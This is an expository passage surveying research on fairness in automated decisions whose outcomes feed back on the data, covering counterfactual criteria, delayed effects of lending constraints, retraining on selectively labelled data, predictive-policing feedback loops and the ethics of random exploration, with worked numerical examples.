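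Mishler and Dalmasso simulate a lender that predicts which loan applicants will become homeowners. In group a, 80% of applicants have a high income, compared with 60% in group b. Without a loan, 30% of low-income applicants and 80% of high-income applicants become homeowners. A loan multiplies the odds of homeownership by ten, which raises these shares to 81% and 98%. The lender has been approving 30% of low-income applicants and 80% of high-income ones, regardless of group.

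The share of low-income applicants who become owners is therefore 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 81% = 45%. For high-income applicants it is 94%. A classifier based on income predicts that high-income applicants will become owners and that low-income applicants will not. In both groups, its positive predictions are right 94% of the time and its negative predictions 55% of the time, so it satisfies equality of predictive values.

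Now the lender tries to help group b by approving more of the people with negative predictions. If it approves 80% of them, 71% become owners (0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 81%).

| | Group a | Group b before | Group b after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income applicants approved | 30% | 30% | 80% |
| Low-income applicants who become owners | 45% | 45% | 71% |
| Negative predictions that are correct | 55% | 55% | 29% |
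| Positive predictions that are correct | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| All applicants who become owners | 84% | 75% | 85% |

Equalized odds can fail in the same way. Mishler and Dalmasso's second classifier gives a positive prediction to a random 31% of people, regardless of income, group or home ownership, so the true and false positive rates are both 31% in each group. If the lender then approves everyone in group b with a positive prediction, the predictions become partly self-fulfilling. Group b's true positive rate rises to 35% and its false positive rate falls to 14%, while both stay at 31% in group a.

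### Harm or success

The lender made things worse for group b by the classifier's own fairness criterion. But an extra 26% of the group's low-income applicants became homeowners, and the overall gap in ownership between the groups fell from about 10 points to almost zero. The negative predictions became less accurate because the lender acted to prevent the predicted outcomes.

The criterion can't distinguish this success from real harm. If the lender had stopped lending to low-income applicants in group b, 30% of them would have become owners, and 70% of the negative predictions would have been correct. This would also violate equality of predictive values, and the predictions would be more accurate for the group that lost its loans.

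In the first case, another lender might still refuse a loan because of a negative prediction, even though most people in group b with that prediction now become owners. Retraining on the new data would correct the predictions until the lender changed its decisions again, though under some conditions repeated retraining converges to a stable model.

### Fairness defined on potential outcomes

To address this, Mishler and Dalmasso define fairness using a potential outcome, usually the outcome without the intervention, Y⁰. Counterfactual equalized odds requires predictions to be independent of group among people with the same Y⁰. In the homeownership example, 70% of people with negative predictions in each group would not become owners without a loan. This percentage stays the same after the change, however many loans the lender makes. A classifier that satisfies such a criterion in training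 therefore still satisfies it after deployment.

*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019) proves that the usual criterion and the counterfactual one can both hold only under strong conditions, and finds in experiments that enforcing the usual one can make a tool less fair by the counterfactual one. Suppose a hospital wants to flag patients who would be readmitted without extra care. Each of two groups has 100 such patients, and the tool flags 60 in each group, so it is fair in the counterfactual sense. But in the past, doctors gave effective care to half of the 60 in group a and to nobody in group b. The records for group a therefore contain only 70 readmissions, and the tool flags 30 of them, or 43%, compared with 60% for group b. If the hospital lowers group a's threshold until the recorded rates match, the tool flags 72 of the 100 patients in group a who need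 care and still only 60 of the 100 in group b.

This remedy requires strong assumptions. One person's outcome must not depend on the decisions made about other people, which would be doubtful if many new loans pushed up house prices. How people respond to the decision must also stay the same. The hospital observes Y⁰ only for patients who received no extra care, which is the selective labels problem again. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* proposes doubly robust estimation of the counterfactual rates, which assumes that outcomes are missing at random and that there is overlap, as in lending.

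The terminology is also confusing. "Counterfactual fairness" usually means that a person's group has no causal effect on the decision, so the counterfactual is a change in the person's race or sex. *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) compares this with a criterion based on potential outcomes under different decisions, and gives examples showing that neither implies the other.

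A more fundamental objection is that such criteria may lead to bad policies. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) proves that for almost every distribution of features and outcomes in a broad class, a policy that satisfies equalized odds is Pareto dominated, meaning some other policy is better by every standard considered. This result extends the paper's analysis of causal criteria, including counterfactual equalized odds.

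In *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods*, Zezulka and Genin (2024) object that counterfactual criteria still don't test whether a policy reduces inequality. The homeownership example supports them, because the counterfactual accuracy of negative predictions is 70% in both groups whether the lender approves 80% of group b's low-income applicants or none.

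### Long-term unemployment in Switzerland

Zezulka and Genin propose to forecast the inequality itself. Their case is an employment service that predicts who will stay unemployed for a long time and uses the predictions to allocate places on training programmes. They want to know how the policy would change the gap in long-term unemployment between women and men. For group a, the forecast is

P_after(Y = 1 | a) = sum over x and d of P_before(Y = 1 | a, x, d) · P_before(x | a) · P_after(D = d | a, x).

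Here Y = 1 means long-term unemployment and d is a programme or no programme. The first two factors come from past records, and the third describes the proposed policy. The formula requires the recorded features to include everything that affects both which programme a person gets and the outcome. The policy also must not send people to programmes that nobody like them attended before, change how well the programmes work, or change who becomes unemployed.

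The data cover people who registered as unemployed in Switzerland in 2003. Zezulka and Genin estimated the effect of six programmes for each of 32,148 people in a test sample. Vocational, computer and language courses lowered the risk of long-term unemployment by 5 to 11 percentage points on average, while job search and employment programmes raised it by 2 to 3 points. Zezulka and Genin then simulated a policy that starts with the people at highest risk and gives each one the most effective programme that still has a free place.

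| Policy | Women | Men | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual allocation in 2003 | 43.6% | 39.7% | 3.9 |
| Unconstrained risk scores | 40.4% | 37.2% | 3.2 |
| Scores with equal opportunity | 40.9% | 36.8% | 4.1 |
| Unconstrained, five times as many places | 35.1% | 34.2% | 0.9 |
| Equal opportunity, five times as many places | 36.2% | 33.2% | 3.0 |

The constraint hurt women because a high risk score was an advantage. Women had higher scores on average, so the unconstrained policy gave them more of the good places. Equal opportunity and demographic parity both made women's scores more like men's, which divided the places about equally and left much of the existing gap.

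The opposite could happen if the service withheld training from people at the highest risk. Austria's employment service has planned something similar, arguing that support would do little for people with very poor prospects. In the simulation, prioritising people at medium risk produced the same overall rate of long-term unemployment as prioritising those at highest risk, and a slightly larger gender gap of 3.4 points. The simulation therefore did not support the claim that this approach saves resources.

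These forecasts depend on estimated effects, which Zezulka and Genin used both to match people to programmes and to calculate the results. This probably makes the matching look more effective than it is, although it does so both with and without the constraint. They also did not account for uncertainty in the estimates, and the gaps at the actual programme sizes differ by less than a point. The differences are larger with five times as many places, but it is less certain that the courses would work as well at that size. If a course helps people partly by moving them ahead of others in the queue for jobs, expanding it would achieve less.

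### Loans that change credit scores

In the cases so far, decisions have changed outcomes but not applicants' features. A loan can also change a borrower's features, because repayment raises their credit score and default lowers it. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) asked in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* whether fairness constraints improve the later scores of the disadvantaged group they are meant to protect.

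In their model, an applicant with score x repays with probability ρ(x), regardless of group. A borrower's score rises by c₊ after repayment and falls by c₋ after default, so the expected change is

Δ(x) = c₊ · ρ(x) − c₋ · (1 − ρ(x)).

Rejected applicants' scores stay the same, so a group's mean score changes only through its accepted applicants. The change is the sum, over all scores x, of the product of the share of the group with score x, the chance of acceptance at that score, and Δ(x), the average change in score for applicants accepted at x.

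Suppose repayment adds 75 points and default costs 150. The bank earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default. Loans then raise scores on average if the chance of repaying is above 67%, but the bank makes money only if it is above 80%. Let the disadvantaged group b have 100 applicants in four bands:

| Applicants | Chance of repaying | Average score change per loan | Bank's average profit per loan | Change in group b's mean score if the bank accepts this band and all better ones |
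|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | +52.5 | +0.5 | +10.5 |
| 20 | 75% | +18.8 | −0.25 | +14.3 |
| 30 | 60% | −15 | −1 | +9.8 |
| 30 | 40% | −60 | −2 | −8.3 |

The last column shows what Liu and colleagues call the outcome curve. As the acceptance rate rises, the gain in the group's mean score grows, then shrinks, and finally becomes a loss. The mean score would stay unchanged at an acceptance rate of about 86%. A bank that maximises profit accepts only the top band. More generally, such a bank never lowers the group's mean score if every loan that is profitable on average also raises the borrower's expected score.

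Demographic parity can put group b almost anywhere on this curve. Suppose 90% of group a's applicants repay with probability 90% and the rest with probability 40%. Without a constraint, the bank accepts 90% of group a and 20% of group b. Under demographic parity it needs a common rate, and the most profitable one depends on how many applicants belong to group b:

| Group b's share of all applicants | Common acceptance rate | Change in group b's mean score |
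|---|---|---|
| More than 2/3 | 20% | +10.5, the same as without the constraint |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | 40% | +14.3 |
| Between 1/5 and 1/3 | 70% | +9.8 |
| Less than 1/5 | 90% | −2.3 |

When group b is small, the bank would rather make bad loans to its members than reject profitable customers in group a. The constraint then leads many people in group b to default. Equal opportunity harms group b even more in this example if the group makes up a tenth of applicants. The bank accepts about 93% of the group, and the group's mean score falls by 3.8 points.

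Liu and colleagues found no general ranking of demographic parity and equal opportunity. They prove that equal opportunity can avoid harm that demographic parity causes if the two groups' score distributions have the same shape, the disadvantaged group's distribution is lower, and lending to everyone in that group with an above-average score for the group would raise its mean score. But equal opportunity can also make the bank lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would without a constraint. This happens if, without the constraint, the group has a lower acceptance rate but a higher true positive rate than the other group, for example because its few creditworthy members have excellent scores.

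Fairness constraints are more likely to help if the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores, since it then lends the group too little. If the bank can predict how loans affect scores, it could instead maximise the group's improvement directly, subject to a limit on lost profit. In the example, it would accept 40% of group b, which reduces its profit on the group from 10 units to 5.

The model covers one round of lending and counts a rise in the credit score as a benefit in itself. It counts no loss for a rejected applicant who had to give up a business or an education, unless one adds a penalty for rejection. Liu and colleagues describe how to do this.

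### Trade-offs before and after deployment

A bank that lends more to a disadvantaged group usually expects to pay for it. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, asked when this expected trade-off disappears once the loans have changed the applicants. They consider a bank that chooses its thresholds to minimise

(1 − λ) · (bank's loss) + λ · (unfairness),

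using data from before deployment. A larger weight λ gives a fairer but initially more costly policy. They then compare the policies again, each on the population it produces. A fairer policy dominates another if it is at least as good on both loss and fairness after deployment, and better on one.

The argument concerns applicants near the bank's break-even point. Suppose the bank earns 1 unit from a repaid loan and loses 5 from a default, so it breaks even on people who repay with probability 5/6. The bank's expected loss from lending to someone just below that point is close to zero. If the borrower repays, their score rises and their chance of repaying the next loan might be 90%, which makes that loan worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 units to the bank. If they default, the bank rejects them next time and loses nothing more. The expected gain from the next round is therefore 5/6 × 0.4, or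 about 0.33 units.

Valdrighi and colleagues prove that under such conditions, every policy with a fairness weight below some positive level is dominated by a fairer one. They use a "Rawlsian" measure of unfairness, the burden on the worse-off group, which gives the bank no reason to reject more people from the other group. If unfairness is instead the gap between the groups, the bank may also reduce it by accepting fewer people from the advantaged group. The result then also requires that the gain on one group outweigh the loss on the other, and that the disadvantaged group not end up ahead.

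They simulated 500,000 white and Black applicants based on the 2003 American credit scores that Hardt and colleagues used. A default lowered a score by 150 points. With the Rawlsian measure, fairness weights below about 0.09 were dominated when repayment raised scores by 37.5 points, below about 0.19 when it raised them by 75, and below about 0.27 when it raised them by 150. At these three weights, the threshold for Black applicants fell from about 655 to 620, 580 and 550 respectively, and the threshold for white applicants stayed the same. With the gap as the measure and a gain of 75 points, the bank's loss after deployment was lowest with no weight on fairness, because the bank rejected more of the white majority as the weight increased.

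The comparison counts only the bank's losses after the scores have changed. Including the first round's losses would make little difference for a small change in the threshold, since loans near the break-even point cost the bank almost nothing, but it could make a large difference for a drop of 100 points.

A better result for the bank also doesn't guarantee a better result for borrowers. Valdrighi and colleagues ran a version in which repayment never raised scores and default lowered them. When they measured the bank's loss by the accuracy of its decisions, fairer policies seemed to improve both accuracy and fairness, although Black applicants became less likely to repay on average. Borrowers who had defaulted had become easier to reject correctly. When they measured the loss by profits on accepted loans only, the false improvement disappeared.

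### People who anticipate the classifier

People can also respond before any decision about them. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, study people who choose whether to comply with a rule, such as a tax law, knowing that a classifier will judge them from noisy data. A favourable decision is worth r to them, an amount that Penn and Patty call the stakes, and complying has a personal cost c. Complying raises the chance of a favourable decision from the false positive rate to the true positive rate, so a person complies if

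c ≤ r · (TPR − FPR).

The share of a group that complies is therefore the share whose cost is below this cutoff. This share depends on the classifier, but most fairness theorems treat it as fixed. By one of these theorems, an informative but imperfect classifier can't satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity if the groups' shares of favourable outcomes differ. Penn and Patty point out that an institution can remove this difference by changing people's incentives.

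Their method first randomises some decisions so that both groups have the same error rates. It then sets the stakes for each group so that the same share of each complies. If error rates depend only on the classifier and on how compliance shows up in the data, the change in behaviour is a prevalence shift, and equalized odds still holds. Predictive parity also holds once the compliance rates are equal.

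The price may be that the same decision has different consequences in different groups. Penn and Patty give three examples with normally distributed costs:

| Mean cost (standard deviation), group a | Mean cost (standard deviation), group b | Comply without incentives, a and b | Incentive | Comply afterwards, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (1) | 1 (1) | 50%, 16% | A reward for group b only | 50% |
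| 0 (2) | 1 (1) | 50%, 16% | The same reward for both | 84% |
| 0 (2) | −1 (1) | 50%, 84% | The same penalty for complying | 16% |

In the top row, complying is harder throughout group b, so under equal stakes fewer of its members would always comply. In the middle row, group a includes some people with very high costs, and a large enough common reward makes the two groups comply at the same rate. In the bottom row, equal stakes can equalise the compliance rates only by making compliance a disadvantage, which defeats the purpose of the rule. All the conditions, including equal stakes and no discouragement of compliance, can be met at once only if the same share of each group has costs below some level that is zero or higher.

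Penn and Patty offer this as a proof of what is possible and don't recommend any particular scheme. To use it, an institution would have to know how the difficulty of changing behaviour is distributed within each group, and it might have to defend fining two people differently for the same offence. The model doesn't fit outcomes that people can't change in response, such as a medical diagnosis or past crimes. It also assumes that people change their actual behaviour. If applicants only rearrange their finances to look creditworthy, and one group can do so more easily, the distribution of features among people with the same outcome changes, so equalized odds can fail as well.

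## Retraining on data chosen by earlier decisions

Many lenders retrain their models regularly on recent borrowers. The old model's decisions determined who received loans, and therefore whose outcomes the new model is trained on. The new model's decisions will in turn determine the training data for the next one. If one model wrongly rejects a certain kind of applicant, the data for the next model contain no evidence of the mistake.

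### Patrols that follow recorded crime

Predictive policing was an early example. In 2016, Lum and Isaac simulated PredPol, a commercial system that forecasts where crimes will occur, using data on drug crime in Oakland. The simulated system kept sending officers back to the same neighbourhoods. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explained this with a simple model. In the model, a city has one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn holds a ball for every crime on record, coloured by area. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols that area. If the officer discovers a crime, the urn gains a ball of that colour.

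If crime is equally common in both areas, the share of patrols that go to A settles at a random level, whose distribution depends only on the balls in the urn at the start. If the urn started with one ball of each colour, every split between the areas is equally likely.

If the crime rates differ even slightly, the result is more extreme. Suppose a patrol discovers a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. With equal numbers of balls, the next new ball belongs to A with probability 10/21, or 47.6%, which is A's correct share of crime. But once A's share of the urn has fallen to 47.6%, the probability drops to 45.2%, because A now has fewer patrols as well as fewer crimes per patrol. The share keeps falling, and in the long run every patrol goes to B.

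Crimes that residents report help somewhat, because they enter the records regardless of where the officer is. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, and the crime rates are 10% in A and 30% in B, A should get 25% of the patrols, but the model gives it about 18%.

Ensign and colleagues correct the feedback loop by discarding some of the discovered crimes. If 90% of patrols go to A and 10% to B, their method discards 90% of the crimes discovered in A and 10% of those discovered in B. With a crime rate of 10% in both areas, 1,000 patrols find 90 crimes in A and 10 in B, and the method keeps 9 from each. It is closely related to inverse probability weighting.

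They tested the correction on Oakland data. One neighbourhood had 609 incidents on record and another had 7, but estimated drug use was much closer, at 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day. In proportion to that use, the first neighbourhood should have received 61% of the patrols. When only discovered crimes were counted, the uncorrected urn sent every patrol there, while the corrected urn sent close to 61%. Filtering PredPol's input in the same way also moved its forecasts towards the right share, though they remained noisy.

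The correction assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go. It also needs patrols in both areas, which the random draw provides. A lender with a fixed threshold gets no such data about the people it rejects.

### Retraining when every outcome is known

Retraining can fail even if no outcomes are missing, because people respond to each new model. Perdomo and colleagues analysed this case in 2020. In their procedure, repeated risk minimisation, an institution deploys a model with parameters θ_t and collects data from the population D(θ_t) that results. It then chooses the next model to minimise the average loss on those data:

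θ_{t+1} = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(X, Y, θ)] over D(θ_t).

A model is performatively stable if retraining on data from its own deployment returns the same model. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that a stable model isn't necessarily the best one, since another model might have a lower loss on the population it produces. One can check stability with data from a single deployment, but finding the best model requires knowing how people would respond to every other model.

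One of their examples is a navigation system that predicts travel times. Suppose drivers avoid routes that look slow, so the actual time on one route is 60 minutes minus half the predicted time. If the system predicts 20 minutes, the drive takes 50. After retraining it predicts 50, and the drive takes 35. The next times are 42.5 and 38.75 minutes, and the predictions approach the stable value of 40. But suppose drivers react three times as strongly, so the actual time is 100 minutes minus 1.5 times the prediction. Starting from a prediction of 42, the drive takes 37 minutes, then 44.5, then 33.25, and the swings keep growing.

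The general condition for convergence is

εβ/γ < 1.

Here ε limits how far the population moves for each unit of change in the model, β limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes with the data, and γ is the minimum curvature of the loss in θ. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the navigation example with squared error, β equals γ, and ε is 0.5 in the first case and 1.5 in the second.

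### A population that never changes

This guarantee no longer holds if the lender retrains only on the people it accepted. Valdrighi and colleagues show this in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* with a population that doesn't respond to the model. For such a population, one round of retraining would be enough if the lender saw every outcome.

Every applicant in their example would repay. Nine tenths have the feature x = −1 and the rest have x = 1. The model predicts that an applicant repays with probability σ(θx), where θ can be anything from 0 to a maximum B, and the lender accepts applicants for whom this is at least 50%. The predictions for the two kinds of applicant always add up to 100%, so they can't both be above 50%. If the lender had every applicant's outcome, the best choice would be θ = 0, which predicts 50% for everyone, so the lender would accept everyone.

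If the lender starts with any θ above 0, it accepts only applicants with x = 1, and they all repay. Raising θ brings the predictions for these borrowers closer to 100%, so retraining moves θ to B, which is as far from the correct value of 0 as θ can get.

If B is 5, the model gives the accepted tenth a 99.3% chance of repaying and everyone else a 0.7% chance. Its average cross-entropy loss is 0.007 among borrowers but about 4.5 among all applicants, compared with 0.69 for θ = 0. The model looks nearly perfect to the lender, who sees only the borrowers' loss, but it rejects 90% of applicants even though all of them would repay.

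The example is contrived, since a slightly more flexible model could predict that everyone repays. But the lender would have no evidence for that prediction either, because its borrowers all have x = 1.

### Planning for the worst among rejected applicants

Valdrighi and colleagues propose a robust version of repeated risk minimisation. It uses the ordinary loss for accepted applicants. For rejected applicants, the lender assumes only that the chance of repaying lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. If ℓ₁ is the loss when a person repays and ℓ₀ the loss when they default, the expected loss at a repayment probability p is

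ℓ₀ + p · (ℓ₁ − ℓ₀).

This is a straight line in p, so the worst case is at one of the limits. The exact maximum has kinks that make it hard to analyse, so they replace it with a smooth function that is never below it:

ℓ₀ + log( e^(l·(ℓ₁ − ℓ₀)) + e^(u·(ℓ₁ − ℓ₀)) ).

The limits come from similar people whom the lender accepted. Suppose 70% of borrowers with a credit score of 60 repay, and the lender assumes that the repayment rate changes by at most 1 percentage point per point of score. Applicants with a score of 50 then repay between 60% and 80% of the time. If an earlier model accepted people with a score of 52, and 65% of them repaid, the range narrows to between 63% and 67%. Old records therefore remain useful, provided that repayment rates for given features don't change. If those rates depend on the deployed model, an extended version of the method widens the limits derived from data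 collected under models unlike the current one.

Let η be the factor εβ/γ from before, and let κ be the largest distance between a robust update and the update with all outcomes. After each round,

new distance to the stable model ≤ κ + η · old distance.

If η is below 1, the distance eventually falls to about κ/(1 − η) or less, which is 2κ for η = 0.5. The lender can reduce κ by rejecting fewer people or narrowing the limits. The theorem shows that the models stay near the stable one, but not that they converge.

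Valdrighi and colleagues tested the method in a lending simulation based on American credit scores, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. Applicants with a better than even chance of repaying gained points and the others lost points, and both changes were larger for people the model favoured. The gap between the limits for rejected applicants soon narrowed to about 10 percentage points, and the limits ended at 16% and 24% on average. The robust method came closer to the stable model than any competitor did, and nearly matched the loss of a lender that saw every outcome.

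Training on accepted people alone did worse, and pooling the last three rounds of them made almost no difference. A doubly robust method diverged, but the test was unfavourable to it because the inclusion probability is 0 or 1 under a threshold, and the experiment replaced it with the model's predicted chance of repayment. When scores reacted more strongly to the model, a method that repeatedly fills in missing outcomes and refits also matched the fully informed lender's loss, although its parameters were further from the stable ones. The robust method's advantage is therefore clearer in its distance from the stable model than in its loss.

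A lender that accepts only applicants above a threshold can't learn from its borrowers how fast repayment rates change among the people it rejects. It needs expert knowledge or some random acceptances. In the simulation, the correct limit on the rate of change was 0.15, and a cautious estimate from 2,000 randomly accepted applicants was 0.287. Using that estimate increased the distance to the stable model from 0.212 to 0.363 but raised the average loss by only 0.001. Setting the limit 50% too low reduced the distance to 0.159, but the theorem no longer applies if the true repayment rates fall outside the assumed range.

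The simulation also included a fairness penalty, the squared difference between the groups' average scores. This is a version of demographic parity, so the lender could compute it for all applicants without knowing any outcomes. Selective labels affected only the accuracy part of the objective, so the good results don't show that the method would work with equal opportunity.

### Gaps that imputation can hide

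Equal opportunity is harder because it depends on outcomes. A lender's own decisions have a true positive rate of 100% among the people it accepted, so a penalty for unequal rates in this sample is always zero and can't influence the model. Other measures can also look too good. In Australian consumer loan data, Coston and colleagues found that evaluating models on funded applications alone understated disparities between regions.

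A lender that fills in the missing outcomes with predictions can measure a gap among all applicants, but prediction errors distort it. Besides the formula for true positive rates given earlier, Valdrighi and colleagues derive a simpler one in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* for qualification parity, which requires the same share of each group to have the favourable outcome. This criterion concerns the population itself, which a lender can influence only gradually. If r is again the share of a group that the lender rejects, and ε the mean prediction error among those people, then

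measured gap = true gap + (r_a · ε_a − r_b · ε_b).

The outcomes of accepted people are correct, so each group's measured repayment rate is too high by r · ε, where r is the share of the group that was rejected and ε is the overestimate of the rejected people's repayment rate. Suppose 60% of group a and 49.5% of group b would repay. The lender rejects 30% of group a and overestimates the repayment rate of those rejected by 5 points, which adds 1.5 points to the group's measured rate. It rejects 60% of group b and overestimates the repayment rate of those rejected by 20 points, which adds 12 points. Both measured rates are then 61.5%, which hides the true gap of 10.5 points.

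The error has the opposite sign for accuracy parity, which requires decisions to be correct equally often in each group. Overestimating how many rejected people would repay makes correct rejections look like mistakes.

The lender doesn't know ε, but it can estimate it from accepted people, weighted to resemble the rejected ones. Pooling all previous rounds makes the weights less extreme. Applicants with a 20% chance of acceptance in each of five rounds, for example, have a 67% chance of acceptance in at least one. Valdrighi and colleagues add a margin for sampling error to the estimate to get a bound ε̄. For qualification and accuracy parity, they then guarantee with high probability that the true gap is at most ω if

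measured gap ≤ ω/2 and r_a · |ε̄_a| + r_b · |ε̄_b| ≤ ω/2.

For a limit of 5 points, the measured gap and the possible distortion must each be at most 2.5 points. With the rejection rates above, error bounds of 2 points for group a and 3 points for group b would be small enough, since 0.3 × 2 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.4. Equal opportunity requires stricter limits.

The proof bounds ε only from above, but the guarantee needs a bound on its absolute value. If a predictor underestimates rejected people's repayment rate by 20 points, ε is −0.2, which satisfies an upper bound of 0.01 even though the error is large. Applying the same sampling argument to −ε would give the missing lower bound.

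### Learning a policy under these limits

Valdrighi and colleagues built these conditions into SELLF, a reinforcement learning algorithm, meaning one that learns by trial and error which decisions bring the most reward over time. It accepts each applicant with some probability and updates those probabilities in three ways:

- It seeks reward, but pays a penalty when the measured gap exceeds ω/2.
- It retrains its outcome predictor on accepted people, reweighted to represent all applicants.
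- It pays a further penalty when the weights become large, which discourages it from almost never accepting certain kinds of people.

SELLF was compared with four algorithms in three simulations based on real data, with a target gap of at most 0.05. PPO maximizes reward alone. POCAR, ELBERT and FOCOPS are also designed to limit the gap, but in these simulations they used the gap measured among accepted people. A version of POCAR with access to all outcomes served as a reference.

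| Algorithm | Lending: gap in true positive rates | Lending: reward | Bail: gap in accuracy | School admissions: gap in qualification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.38 | 1,625 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| POCAR | 0.37 | 1,627 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| FOCOPS | 0.41 | 1,627 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| ELBERT | 0.30 | 1,630 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| POCAR with all outcomes | 0.05 | 1,157 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| SELLF | 0.03 | 1,246 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

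In lending, the three algorithms with a fairness penalty did little better than PPO, because the gap they penalised was always zero. SELLF reduced the true gap to 0.03 according to the table, or 0.05 according to the accompanying text. The raw rewards include the 1,000 units every lender started with, which makes SELLF's lower earnings look closer to the others' than they were. SELLF gained about 246 units, while the lenders with large gaps gained about 625 to 630. SELLF still earned more than the version of POCAR that saw all outcomes.

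The admissions simulation used data on 10,000 applicants from São Paulo who took Brazil's national school exam. A programme chose whom to prepare for the exam and tried to equalise pass rates between white students and Black or brown students. No algorithm brought the gap near 0.05, not even the one with all outcomes. The groups started with unequal chances of passing, and the programme's decisions could change those chances only to a limited extent, so better measurement could not help much.

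SELLF's guarantee requires overlap, meaning that every kind of applicant it might reject has had some chance of acceptance. Valdrighi and colleagues also tested a version that violates this mildly by rejecting everyone whose acceptance probability would be below 25%. The violation didn't ruin the result in lending, where the gap was 0.05 and the reward was 1,326.

### What random acceptance reveals

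Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues proved in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019) that a lender with a fixed threshold can keep a bad rule forever. If the initial rule is too strict, and retraining never leads the lender to accept a kind of applicant it used to reject, some applicants who deserve loans will never get them. This can happen with algorithms that change their decisions only after making errors on the training data. If every borrower repays, the data contain no errors, so the algorithm doesn't relax the rule.

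They illustrated a related problem with American credit scores and a lender that needs 70% of its loans to be repaid. The lender first accepted everyone above an initial threshold, then fitted a model to 10,000 scores and used it for all later decisions. When the initial threshold was 650 or higher, the resulting rules were almost worthless to the lender, however much data it collected. The rules still satisfied demographic parity, so checking that criterion would not have revealed the problem.

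The remedy is to give every kind of applicant some chance of acceptance. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that the lender can then use inverse probability weights to estimate the profit and fairness of any other rule, and can find a rule as close to the best as it likes. The chance can be small, and the lender doesn't have to pick applicants at random. Accepting every hundredth applicant it would otherwise reject would also work.

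Random acceptance also lets the lender set the acceptance probabilities itself, so it doesn't have to estimate them as it would when correcting past data. If only recorded features and a random number determine who gets an offer, outcomes are missing at random by design. Loan officers' private impressions then can't distort the sample, although applicants who turn down the offer still can.

Even a few random acceptances give a rough estimate. If the lender in the three-band example accepts 10 of group b's 100 low scorers at random, its estimate of their repayment rate has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Accepting 40 at random would halve that error.

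Kilbertus and colleagues recommend a rule that accepts everyone the model classifies as a good risk and randomises only among the rest, with better chances for those closer to the threshold. Rejecting good applicants at random would waste money and be hard to justify to them.

Kilbertus and colleagues tried this on the COMPAS records of criminal defendants, treating release as acceptance. Policies with some randomness did slightly worse at first than a fixed threshold. By about the 100th of 200 rounds, their average benefit since the start was higher, and they had smaller gaps in acceptance rates between groups, without any fairness constraint. The researchers note that the COMPAS data probably have selective labels too, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened to real defendants.

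*Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) reports similar simulations, in which simple exploration guided by uncertainty improved fairness without reducing the decision-maker's benefit. But exploration doesn't always make decisions fairer. In one of Kilbertus and colleagues' artificial populations, the more profitable rules had larger gaps in acceptance rates between groups, and the lender still needed an explicit fairness constraint.

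### Who pays for the information

The cost of lending to applicants the lender would normally reject depends on how wrong its beliefs about them are. If the lender earns 1 unit from a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, ten loans to people who repay 40% of the time lose 20 units on average. If nine of the ten repay, the loans earn 5 units, and the lender discovers that it has been turning away good customers.

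Lending to learn who repays can also harm borrowers. Under the credit score model from the previous section, a person with a 40% chance of repaying loses 60 points on average by getting a loan. The information mostly benefits later applicants, who may get loans because earlier borrowers showed that people like them repay.

Spreading the burden of exploration evenly may conflict with minimising it. In *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, Baek (2021) studied learning problems with several groups and measured the burden by regret, the benefit lost by not always choosing the best action. The policies with the lowest total regret divided it least fairly, and placed it on the most disadvantaged groups when possible. Baek proposes the Nash bargaining solution instead, which maximises the product of the groups' gains. For two groups, gains of 10 and 1 have a larger sum than gains of 5 and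 4, but a smaller product. Baek found that such policies sacrifice little total benefit, and illustrated them with dosing of the blood thinner warfarin across races and age groups.

*Signed Exposure* (2026) points out that uncertainty can determine who bears the burden, because an exploring algorithm picks people it has little data on. In its simulations of attention that can harm the people who receive it, giving the groups equal exposure left one with 1.47 times the other's burden. The algorithm could learn to equalise the burdens with almost no added loss. A lender with little data on a minority group might likewise make most of its experimental loans to that group, giving its members more chances to borrow but also more chances to default.

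The main argument for exploration is that a fixed threshold also does harm, which is harder to see. In the three-band example, the lender rejects 40 creditworthy low scorers each time it applies the rule, and nobody learns that they would have repaid. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* argues that assuming every rejected applicant would have defaulted is especially harmful to marginalised groups, about whom lenders often have less data. It recommends exploring more where uncertainty is greater, within the decision-maker's tolerance for risk, and distinguishes this from favouring groups because they are minorities.

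The argument against exploration is that identical applicants get different decisions by luck, and some become subjects of an experiment mainly for other people's benefit. *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (2022) raises a similar concern about trials that adapt as they go, since some subgroups may receive inferior treatments more often while the algorithm is learning. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) describes conditions under which certain linear models learn well enough without deliberate exploration, so each person can get the decision that currently looks best for them. It leaves open the ethics of exploration in other cases.

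The case for random acceptance seems strongest for small loans to people just below the threshold. They want the loan, the expected loss is low, and the lender can absorb much of the harm by forgiving the debt if they default. Random release on bail is harder to justify, because the defendant gains freedom while other people bear part of the risk. Kilbertus and colleagues regard releasing defendants by a coin flip as unethical or too costly, although their theorem requires only a small chance of release. In policing, exploration may mean searching people whom officers have no reason to suspect. Most of them would be innocent and would get nothing in return, so the case for random loans doesn't automatically extend to these searches.
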